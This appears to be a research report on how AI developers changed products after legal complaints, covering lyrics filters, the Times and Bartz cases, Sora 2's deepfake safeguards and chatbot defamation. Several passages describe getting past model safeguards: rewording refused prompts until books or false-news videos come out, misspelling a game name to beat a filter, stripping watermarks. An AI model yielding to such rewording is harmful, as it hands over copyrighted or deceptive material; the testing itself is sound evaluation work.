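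Keeping lyrics out of the training data would be much harder. Anthropic argued that it would be "virtually impossible" to exclude an undefined amount of unknown material (Silicon Republic's *Anthropic wins against music publishers with rejected injunction* (2025)). Lyrics appear on fan sites, in forums and in news stories, often without the owner's name. Anthropic has since told the court that it needed essentially all public web text to build Claude and collected lyrics only as a by-product (PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026)). Removing songs from an existing model would require retraining it or using "unlearning" methods that often leave some of the text recoverable.

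A developer worried about a suit over outputs therefore has a good reason to choose the filter. Because the filter takes little work to build, it probably did not take many engineers away from other safety work, although years of litigation may have taken up far more of the company's attention.

### The New York Times and OpenAI's "rare bug"

The New York Times first raised its concerns with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in April 2023. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a New York federal court on 27 December, after negotiations failed. The newspaper filed 100 examples with its complaint, showing OpenAI's GPT-4 model reproducing long passages of Times articles, often almost word for word. The Times had given the model the beginning of each article and let it continue.

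OpenAI replied 12 days later in a blog post, *OpenAI and journalism* (2024), calling such repetition "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero". It also accused the Times of manipulating its prompts, and noted that the articles were years old and had spread to many other websites. That spread could matter, since models are more likely to memorise a text that appears many times in their training data. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its results. Needing so many attempts makes the bug less likely to affect ordinary users, but in making this argument OpenAI did not dispute that the model could reproduce the articles.

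The post gave no deadline and no figure for how often the bug occurred, so it is impossible to calculate a fix time like the one for Claude's guardrails or to tell whether the suit sped up work OpenAI was already doing.

An earlier incident has much clearer dates. In the summer of 2023 OpenAI learned that ChatGPT's browsing feature could show users the full text of a web page, including some pages behind paywalls. It withdrew the feature on 3 July, about six months before the Times sued, saying it wanted to do right by content owners. It brought the feature back 86 days later, on 27 September. Publishers may have had more influence as potential plaintiffs and business partners than they later had in court. But switching off a browsing feature is also far easier than removing memorised articles from a model.

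Outside measurements of memorised text have mostly used books. In March 2024 Patronus AI, a company that evaluates language models, gave four leading models 100 prompts designed to elicit passages from copyrighted books. GPT-4 produced copyrighted text in response to 44% of them, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 to 8%. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users receive such passages. But two months after OpenAI's reply to the Times, GPT-4 was evidently still reproducing protected text often when asked for it.

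Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from newer systems. They gave each model a short opening passage and asked it to continue. If a model refused, they tried many randomly altered versions of the request until one worked, then kept asking for more. They recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 needed far more attempts and stopped after 4%. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without altering any requests.

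The two tests used different methods, so the fall from 44% to 4% does not measure OpenAI's progress. The later result is consistent with OpenAI having made it harder to extract text from its models. The Claude result is more surprising, because Anthropic released that model in February 2025, a month after it promised to keep guardrails against copyrighted outputs on new models. The agreement's reporting procedure covers only the publishers' songs, and Anthropic may have protected lyrics better than novels. But the study did not test lyrics, and most users would never make the effort its method required.

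Copyrighted text stored in a model could become a legal problem even if a filter keeps all of it out of the model's output. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and that this in itself infringed copyright. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling.

In the Times case, Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to continue in spring 2025, and the two sides were still fighting over evidence in January 2026. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, wrote in its October 2026 securities filing that courts had not authoritatively resolved how parts of copyright law apply to training (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). The Times's claim about training therefore still had no definitive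 answer almost three years after the newspaper sued.

### The order to preserve users' chats

The Times suit also affected ChatGPT users who had no part in it. The newspaper wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated its articles to users, and worried that OpenAI was deleting conversations that could show this. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but now had to keep them indefinitely, even if a user had asked for their removal or a privacy law required their removal.

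The order covered the free version of ChatGPT and the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, which together had hundreds of millions of users. It also covered many developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, as were developers whose agreements with OpenAI barred it from storing their data. Large customers could therefore avoid the order by contract, an option not available to people who had asked ChatGPT about an illness or a divorce.

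One user tried to intervene, arguing that the order violated the privacy of people who had no say in it. Wang refused and denied that she had created a mass surveillance programme. The order only required OpenAI to store the chats, and courts routinely require companies to keep evidence. Stein upheld it in June after OpenAI objected. But stored chats can be stolen, and later court orders can require OpenAI to hand them over. The private suit therefore created a diffuse harm, because each user bore a small risk that hardly justified paying a lawyer.

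OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, 136 days after the order. Some of the data already stored remained under legal hold. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld this in January 2026. Removing names and addresses lowers the risk to users, but what they describe in a chat can still identify them.

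### Bartz v. Anthropic: a payment and some deleted files

Andrea Bartz, a thriller novelist, and two other authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train AI. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, a defence in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. But he did not excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library. He later allowed the authors to sue on behalf of other copyright owners whose books were pirated.

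That decision greatly increased Anthropic's possible losses. For the 482,460 works in the eventual settlement, damages would have ranged from about $362 million at the statutory minimum of $750 per work to over $72 billion at the $150,000 maximum for wilful copying. The parties announced a settlement on 26 August 2025, as the period for gathering evidence was about to end (*Bartz v Anthropic Case Management Statement* (2026)). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work before legal fees and other costs.

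The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated libraries and all copies derived from them within 30 days of the final judgment, and to certify in writing that it has done so, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Destroying these files does not change Claude. Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of the two libraries was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Some authors asked the court to make Anthropic delete models or name sources in Claude's answers. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, refused because these requests went beyond the settlement (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026)). Tod Cohen, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*,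 considered the deal good for Anthropic because it had to delete the pirated data but could keep its models.

The settlement requires Anthropic to pay but does not require it to change Claude, though it could still influence the company's later choices. The authors gave up claims over past copying for training, but not over Claude's outputs or anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards, so they can sue again if Claude reproduces their books.

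Whether $1.5 billion is enough to deter a company of Anthropic's size is disputed. Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint* (2026), filed in August over song lyrics, called the sum a mere cost of doing business for a company it valued at $2 trillion. The settlement was 0.075% of that valuation. But deterrence depends more on what the company gained by breaking the law. If a book costs $20, Anthropic paid about 155 times the price of a legal copy, which is a strong reason to buy books in future. It had already begun to buy and scan printed books in 2024, months before the authors sued. The payment gives it much less reason to stop training on books, since Alsup had ruled that such training was lawful.

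The case also shows how much easier it is to compensate people whose losses can be traced through a register. No comparable register exists for people misled by chatbots. The settlement class included only books with a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration. The administrator found the owners through the Copyright Office, more than 170 publishers and several authors' organisations, and successfully sent notices covering 99.5% of the works. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of them. Authors who had never registered their books received nothing, though they can still sue.

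Even these well-documented victims waited a long time for their money. Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several appeals followed. Two law firms also appealed their exclusion from the $101 million in legal fees, as Law360 reported in *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced that the first payments would go out in the week of 23 November 2026, more than two years after the suit began. They were to cover about 70% of each award, with the rest due after Anthropic's last payment into the fund.

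### The publishers' long fight over training

Rich plaintiffs do not always get quick fixes. The music publishers, for example, had excellent lawyers and a precise list of songs, but more than three years after suing, they had not stopped Anthropic from training on lyrics. Someone with a much weaker claim could get a picture removed from X within a day by sending a copyright notice.

On 25 March 2025 Lee refused to order Anthropic to keep the publishers' lyrics out of future training. The request would not have forced Anthropic to retrain or withdraw any existing model, TechSpot reported, but Lee found it "elusive and poorly defined", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025). The publishers could not tell her how many songs the request would cover, and she saw no manageable way to enforce it. They had listed 500 songs but wanted protection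 for their whole catalogues, which change as they buy and sell rights.

The court also refused because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025). The publishers sell licences, so if they win, a court can award them the licence fees they missed. The publishers responded that they would "pursue vigorously" the damages they were owed (Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers 'remain very confident' of winning Anthropic case*).

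A day after refusing the injunction, Lee dismissed most of the publishers' other claims, including those that held Anthropic responsible for its users' infringement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she let them try again. According to Loeb & Loeb, the amended claims survived a second challenge later that year, partly because the publishers argued that people would use Claude to get lyrics. But Anthropic says the publishers dropped the claims over its users' infringement the night before its April 2026 brief.

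The central question is still whether training on the lyrics was fair use. In March 2026 the publishers asked Lee to rule that it was not, in a motion covering 499 songs (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)). Anthropic answered that the use was transformative, meaning it served a new purpose. It also pointed out that Universal had told investors that month it saw no sign of AI materially diluting its royalties. That statement weakens the publishers' account of their losses, although a licence fee they never received could be a loss even if their existing royalties held up.

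Lee heard both sides on 21 October 2026 but did not rule (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026)). Law360 reported that she appeared open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that AI-written "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (*Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another hearing soon after, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

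The publishers filed a second, larger suit in January 2026, which has not yet produced a fix. It covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. In early November a judge dismissed the claims but allowed the publishers to amend them (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

Cost and law probably explain better than the publishers' wealth why Anthropic agreed to keep the lyrics filter but fought over training. Keeping the filter cost Anthropic little, and it gained nothing by defending Claude's right to recite songs. A ban on training would have threatened the way it builds every model, so it had good reason to fight for years. The training may also have been lawful. If Lee rules that it was infringement, Anthropic may have to pay for licences or train without the songs,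 which would be a much deeper change than the filter.

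## Sora 2: film characters, famous faces and everyone else

Anthropic took more than a year to give the music publishers a binding promise on lyrics, but OpenAI restricted film characters in its new video app, Sora, three days after releasing it in autumn 2025. Within three weeks it had also responded to complaints about videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the actor Bryan Cranston. None of these complainants had sued over the app. People without an agent or an estate got less help, and the safeguards against invented news footage remained weak.

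Sora 2, the model behind the app, turned a written description into a short video with sound. OpenAI released it on 30 September 2025, at first only to invited users in the United States and Canada. Users could record their face and voice as a "cameo" and let friends, or everyone, put them in videos.

### Three days from opt-out to opt-in

OpenAI set opposite rules for people and for characters. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app blocked videos of real people unless they had recorded a cameo and agreed to its use. Characters were available unless their owner objected. OpenAI told studios and talent agencies about this policy, but owners had to name each character separately rather than exclude a whole catalogue (*OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025)). Disney opted out early, and users reported that they could not generate Spider-Man or Darth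 Vader (Jackson, *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* (2025)). Users could still make SpongeBob SquarePants give a speech as a dictator.

The characters' owners had a strong claim. US copyright protects distinctive characters, and a company normally needs permission before copying one. The owners could also seek statutory damages. Disney and Universal had sued the image generator Midjourney over their characters in June 2025, so OpenAI had good reason to expect similar lawsuits. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley warned that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits" (CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025)).

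In *Sora update #1*, posted on 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". He wrote that the change would come "soon", but OpenAI added new filters the same day, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood's Uneasy Alliance With AI*.

The film industry's public demand came three days later. In *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), Charles Rivkin, chairman of the Motion Picture Association, called for "immediate and decisive action" and insisted that OpenAI, not rightsholders, had to prevent infringement. The filters were already in use by then, so his statement cannot have prompted them. Private complaints may have prompted them, since Altman mentioned feedback from rightsholders, and fear of a lawsuit may have too.

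OpenAI's fix was a narrow filter, and the model could evidently still draw the characters. Sora refused a reporter's request for "Animal Crossing gameplay", but it produced an accurate copy of Nintendo's game when asked for a 2017 game called "crossing aminal" (404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem*). The filter also blocked too much. Eight days after the launch, it rejected Dracula and the early Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie*, characters that anyone may use (404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails*). Some users called the app "completely boring and useless", according to Futurism's *It's Just a Jake*. Unlike Claude's lyrics filter, this one removed something that had drawn many users to the product, and OpenAI still introduced it within days.

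### Martin Luther King Jr. and Bryan Cranston

Sora's rule on consent did not cover the dead. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and saying racist things. His daughter Bernice King publicly asked them to stop, and on 16 October, 16 days after the launch, OpenAI blocked new videos of him. Graves (2025), in *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, quotes a joint statement in which OpenAI and King's estate said the company had acted at the estate's request. The date of that request is not public, so OpenAI may have taken much less than 16 days to act on it.

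US law generally does not allow relatives to sue for defamation of a dead person. The estate's best claim was probably under the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, face and voice. California gives this right to heirs for 70 years after a celebrity's death, while some states have no such right. The Supreme Court of Georgia, King's home state, ruled in 1982 that the right survives death, in a case about plastic busts of King. His estate also owns the copyright in the "I Have a Dream" speech, which some Sora videos altered.

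Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that this patchwork can leave "little legal downside to just letting things ride unless and until someone complains" (NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*). OpenAI's new policy fits her description because it relied on representatives of other dead public figures to ask for a block. A historical figure without an active estate might have nobody to make the request.

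Cranston was alive and had not agreed to appear, so OpenAI's rules should have protected him from the start. His talent agency, UTA, found a video in which Michael Jackson met Walter White, Cranston's character in *Breaking Bad*. According to Ma's *OpenAI backtracks after copyright battle with Bryan Cranston and Hollywood studios*, the agency told Cranston and Sony Pictures Television, which made the series, and weeks of lobbying and legal threats followed. Cranston could have relied on his right of publicity, and Sony on its copyright in the character.

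On 20 October, 20 days after the launch, OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, three talent organisations and the actors' union (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The company said it had strengthened its guardrails against copying people's faces and voices without consent, and promised to respond quickly to complaints. The promise covered "all artists, performers, and individuals", so a private person could benefit too, but would have had to find the video without an agency's help.

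Agencies can also object for many people at once, while an ordinary person can object only for herself. eWeek's *Hollywood Agencies and Studios Push Back on Sora 2* reported that WME, another large agency, told OpenAI that all its clients were opting out.

### People without an agent or an estate

Strangers began to misuse other people's faces within a day of the launch. YouTuber Justine Ezarik had let anyone use her cameo, and an account called "JustineLover" posted videos of her splattered with sticky white liquid. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley's hottest new social network* (2025) reports that the account later disappeared and that Ezarik checked the app for videos to delete. By 10 October the journalist Taylor Lorenz had revealed that her stalker was using Sora to make videos of her. Later that month another journalist, Katie Notopoulos, found that a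 stranger had made a video in which she appeared pregnant, on a profile full of similar videos of women.

All three women had large audiences, which is partly why their cases are known. Victims with no audience are harder to find, and no one seems to have counted them.

OpenAI responded to some of this criticism on 5 October, five days after the launch, by letting users set limits on their cameos, such as no political videos or no use of a certain word. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora* describes the change as a response to criticism of abusive deepfakes. This product setting was a deeper kind of fix than the filters for King and Cranston, and it came sooner. However, it relied on users to foresee how a stranger might abuse their face.

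Sexual harassment that involves no nudity is hard to filter. A classifier can look for naked bodies, but a clothed pregnant woman also appears in many harmless videos. The programmer Simon Willison said the problem seemed "intractable" because there are so many fetishes to recognise (Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*). OpenAI's tests covered nudity better, and in them its safeguards stopped 98.4% of unsafe sexual videos that used a real person's likeness.

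OpenAI published results for six categories: sexual content with a real person's likeness, sexual content without one, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism. It gave no figures for harassment without nudity, non-sexual impersonation, false news or copyright. Copyright holders are strong plaintiffs, so the weakness of plaintiffs alone doesn't explain the gaps.

Sora 2's safeguards stopped 95.1% of violent test videos, but from mid-October an account on X posted dozens of AI-generated videos that appeared to show women and girls being strangled (404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled*). The people in such videos may not exist, and if they don't, there is no one to bring a lawsuit.

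Even an identifiable victim who wasn't famous would have had little financial reason to sue. California's publicity statute protects everyone and sets minimum damages of $750 for commercial uses. An actor can also claim the large fee a company would normally pay him, but most people have no such fee to claim. OpenAI could also argue that the user who made the video was responsible. Anyone who recorded a cameo had accepted OpenAI's terms, which generally include an arbitration clause for US customers.

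### Invented news and removable watermarks

On 14 October two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked Sora for videos of 20 false claims then spreading online. If Sora refused, they reworded the request up to twice. It produced videos for 16 of the claims, 11 on the first attempt. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) describes videos of a fake Moldovan official destroying ballots and a fake toddler in the custody of US immigration officers. Because the test covered only 20 claims, the true success rate for similar claims could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. The analysts excluded claims about named officials, whom OpenAI had promised to block, so the test gives little evidence about that protection.

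A voter fooled by the ballot video has almost no claim against OpenAI. Coca-Cola and Delta, which can afford to sue, might have had trademark or defamation claims over two of the other fakes. One showed a fictional Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing the company's withdrawal from the Super Bowl, and the other showed a Delta passenger being removed from a flight over his hat. OpenAI evidently did not protect the companies in advance just because they were wealthy, and there is no sign that either had complained.

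In the same test, on 10 October, Sora refused to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by name but made a lookalike when an analyst asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The request for a "wartime chief" failed on 15 and 16 October. Zelensky was unlikely to sue, so OpenAI may simply have been enforcing its own ban on public figures.

OpenAI relied partly on labels to limit deception. It promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that every video would carry a visible watermark at launch, along with hidden data recording the video's origin. NewsGuard removed the watermark with a free online tool in about four minutes. Social networks often discard the hidden data, which OpenAI could not fix alone. The Washington Post tested eight platforms with an AI-generated video and found that all of them removed the data, according to the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube added a warning,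 and it was out of sight in the video's description.

A working label does not always help either. Three Sora videos that supposedly showed police pepper-spraying protesters drew millions of views with their watermarks intact.

OpenAI loosened some protections over the following months. By March 2026 it was promising visible watermarks on "many" videos instead of all of them, although videos made from photos of people would still carry one when users shared them. It had also lifted the ban on uploading such photos that was in place at launch. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users only had to state that the people in the photo had consented, and stricter filters then applied. The people pictured therefore depended on the uploader to tell the truth about their consent.

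On 10 November 2025, the consumer group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2. Its letter, *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), covered the harassment of women and the damage to public trust in video as well as Hollywood's complaints. OpenAI kept the app running. J.B. Branch, who wrote the letter, said the deals with King's family and Cranston were "all well and good if you're famous" (Ortutay and O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI accused of 'consistent and dangerous pattern' rushing product to market*).

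| Who complained | Possible legal claim | What changed | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of characters | Copyright | Narrow filter | 3 |
| Users worried about their cameos | Right of publicity, usually for small sums | Product setting | 5 |
| King's estate | Right of publicity, copyright in speeches | Narrow filter | 16 or fewer |
| Cranston, his union and agencies | Right of publicity | Stronger filters for faces and voices | 20 or fewer |
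| Public Citizen | Probably none of its own | Withdrawal, for other stated reasons | 208 |

### Was it the threat of a lawsuit?

OpenAI changed Sora after Hollywood complained, without waiting for a suit, but legal risk was only one of its reasons. It also wanted the studios as partners. In the same post that promised owners more control, Altman proposed sharing revenue with those who let users generate their characters. Disney agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The two motives are hard to separate, because a studio's permission is valuable mainly when using its characters without permission is illegal. Private people could not offer OpenAI a valuable licence or threaten it with a large claim.

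Bad press is a reasonable explanation for the King decision, since the videos were racist and the victim was a national hero. It also explains the cameo settings better than a lawsuit does. But reporters covered the strangling videos and the false news too, and OpenAI seems to have announced no comparable agreement with anyone representing those victims. Part of the difference may be technical, since engineers can block King's name and face far more easily than they can teach a filter which news events really happened.

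The threat of lawsuits explains OpenAI's reversal on characters better than it explains Sora's original design. At launch, OpenAI required consent from living people, most of whom would never sue, while Disney had to opt out to keep its characters from being used. If expected damages alone had set the rules, the studios should have had the stronger protection. OpenAI may have accepted more legal risk with characters because they attracted so many users. It also had separate reasons to block nudity, which the Take It Down Act had made risky that May.

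### The end of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The stricter filters may have contributed to the fall, though many new apps lose users early on. OpenAI's stated reason for the closure was growing demand for computing power, and it moved the Sora team to research for robotics (Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*).

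The app closed on 26 April, 167 days after Public Citizen's letter. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that OpenAI planned to end developers' access on 24 September. The company also dropped its plans for video in ChatGPT.

The Disney partnership ended with the app. Disney was to have received its stake through stock warrants, with no cash licence fee (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal*, 2026), and no money changed hands. Critics complained that the closure gave nothing to people whom Sora videos had already harmed (Field, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, 2026). Copies of the videos remained on other sites after the app closed.

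## False statements about named people: blocked names and unsolved guessing

OpenAI blocked names in ChatGPT long before it blocked Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write "Brian Hood", "Jonathan Turley" or one of a few other names. Hood had threatened to sue because ChatGPT described him as a criminal, and Turley had complained publicly about an invented scandal. The block kept both names out of ChatGPT's answers, but the model could still make up similar stories about other people. Language models often guess when they lack the answer, and in November 2026 OpenAI's best model still guessed on 59% of the test questions it could not answer correctly.

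### Which false statements can lead to a lawsuit

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court set out what a defamation plaintiff must show under state law. The statement must be damaging, refer to the plaintiff, reach a third party who would understand it as damaging, and cause an injury. Delaware does not require proof of financial loss for some accusations, such as committing a serious crime.

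Most chatbot mistakes fail this test because they are not about a particular person. If ChatGPT gives the wrong date for a battle or the wrong dose of a medicine, no living person's reputation suffers. A user who takes the wrong dose and falls ill might sue for the injury, as some families of chatbot users have done over harmful advice, but would have to prove that the answer caused the harm.

In the United States, public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that those responsible for the statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Private individuals usually have to prove only carelessness. When a model writes a sentence that no employee has read, it is hard to show that anyone at the company knew it was false. A letter of complaint makes this easier, because the company can no longer claim it didn't know if the model repeats the statement. Developers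 therefore have a much stronger legal reason to block the specific falsehoods people report than to prevent those they haven't heard about.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

Hood was a mayor in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT generated a claim that he was among those found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, which belongs to the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes, and nobody charged him with a crime. In March 2023 the lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error or face a lawsuit.

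TechSpot reports that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements about Hood and blocked his name. The exact date is not public. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, written when the other names emerged, mentions a reader's comment about Hood from a year and a half earlier, so the block was probably in use by mid-2023, within a few months of the threat.

The other names were Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, Guido Scorza and David Mayer. Turley and Zittrain are American law professors. ChatGPT had linked Turley to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened, and cited a Washington Post article in support. Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority, which had forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month in 2023. OpenAI did not explain the individual blocks, and it is unclear which David Faber it meant to protect.

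The block was a separate filter that checked each answer before it reached the user, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. When one of the names came up, ChatGPT stopped with an error message. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) noted that this happened only in the consumer apps. Developers building on OpenAI's models could still get answers containing the names, and their customers could presumably still read false stories about Hood.

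OpenAI's spokesman, Metin Parlak, said ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The company also said a tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. OpenAI fixed the error for that name within days, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that several other names still produced an error.

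Privacy is a plausible reason for blocking Scorza, since European law lets people ask companies to correct or delete data about them. Hood and Turley had complained about falsehoods, so fear of a lawsuit is a better explanation in their cases. Techdirt's article describes the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats. However, OpenAI did not block the name of Mark Walters, an American radio host who had sued it for defamation in 2023. The company may have expected to beat him in court, or it may have used blocks mainly to keep complaints from becoming lawsuits.

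The blocks also affected people who had never complained. Another Jonathan Turley could not get ChatGPT to finish a letter that included his own name, and a teacher with a David Faber in her class could not use it to sort a list of pupils. ChatGPT stopped repeating the false claim about Hood, but it also stopped describing his real record as a whistleblower. One of the blocked professors told a reporter that he had noticed the problem a while ago and did not know the reason, so OpenAI had apparently not told him. Blocking only the false claims would have avoided most of these problems, but that is harder because a false accusation can take countless forms. A name filter, like the lyrics filter, needs only a list of words to match.

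### What the defamation suits changed

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost when a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for the company on 19 May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint that had nothing to do with Walters, and the summary described the complaint as accusing him of fraud and embezzlement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first over defamation by a chatbot.

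Cason found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the summary as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that OpenAI had warned users about errors and that the journalist admitted he had not believed the summary. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it knew its model made things up and still marketed it as a research tool, but he had no evidence that anyone there could have known this particular answer would probably be false. The ruling thus credits developers for warning users about errors, which takes far less work than preventing them.

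Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, did better against Meta. He sued in April 2025 over false claims by its chatbot, including that he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, apologised and admitted that an earlier fix had not solved the underlying problem. The two sides settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on bias in AI. His advice could lead to a deeper change than a name block, but Meta does not seem to have published any measure of whether its chatbot now invents fewer facts about other people.

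Starbuck's dispute with Google has lasted much longer. On 13 December 2023 he complained in a post on X that tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February she told him that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He wrote to Google's legal department twice in the summer of 2025 and sued on 22 October, 679 days after his post. The complaint lists 22 false statements, including invented accusations of rape and an invented conviction for assault. All of them date from the 11 weeks or so after his first letter.

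PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that Starbuck sought $15 million from Google. Google replied that the case mostly concerned errors by its old Bard chatbot that it had "addressed in 2023". That reply does not fit the dates in the complaint.

On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. She noted that Cason had ruled for OpenAI only after both sides had gathered evidence about OpenAI's warnings, and found that Starbuck's letters might help show that Google knew of the problem. At this early stage, she had to accept any allegation that could be true. One was that false statements about Starbuck had reached 2,843,917 people, a figure that came from Google's own AI. Chatbots do not normally have access to records of how many people have seen a statement, so the AI may have invented the figure too.

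Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a stronger case because it appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, allegedly included a claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract. Wolf River sued in March 2025, claimed losses of $24.7 million for the previous year, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed a 30-day deadline, so the case returned to state court in January 2026. No court appears to have ruled on the defamation claim since.

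Companies do not always add even a narrow filter after a complaint. James Keene alleges that AI Overviews wrongly described him as serving a life sentence, first in May 2025 and again in 2026, long after he says he told Google of the error. The software may have confused him with a suspected serial killer he befriended in prison, a story told in the television series *Black Bird*. A federal judge let part of Keene's suit proceed in September 2026. His amended complaint alleges that the false statements continued until at least late that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

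In June 2026 a Munich court went further and held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, which had linked two local publishing companies to fraudulent schemes. Google had not corrected the claims after a cease-and-desist letter, ASIS International (2026) reports. According to Deutsche Welle's Richard Connor, the court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and rejected its defence that users knew not to trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal, Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling*. Even if it loses, it may be able to comply by blocking those claims about the two companies.

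| Dispute | Position in early December 2026 | Known change to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Hood's threat to OpenAI | Never reached court | Narrow filter on his name |
| Walters v. OpenAI | OpenAI won in May 2025 | None |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Settled in August 2025 | Advice on bias, with unknown effect |
| Starbuck v. Google | Continuing | None |
| Wolf River v. Google | Continuing in state court | None |
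| Keene v. Google | Continuing in part | None |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Google lost and said it would appeal | Court order to stop the false claims |

### Why models guess

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text. Facts about a president appear in that text thousands of times, so the model usually learns them well. A small-town mayor may appear only a few times, and the model then produces whatever would be typical in that context. True reports about Hood would have placed his name close to words such as "bribery" and "court", which could explain why ChatGPT described the whistleblower as a criminal. The text also contains few admissions of ignorance for the model to learn from, because people seldom write web pages about facts they do not know.

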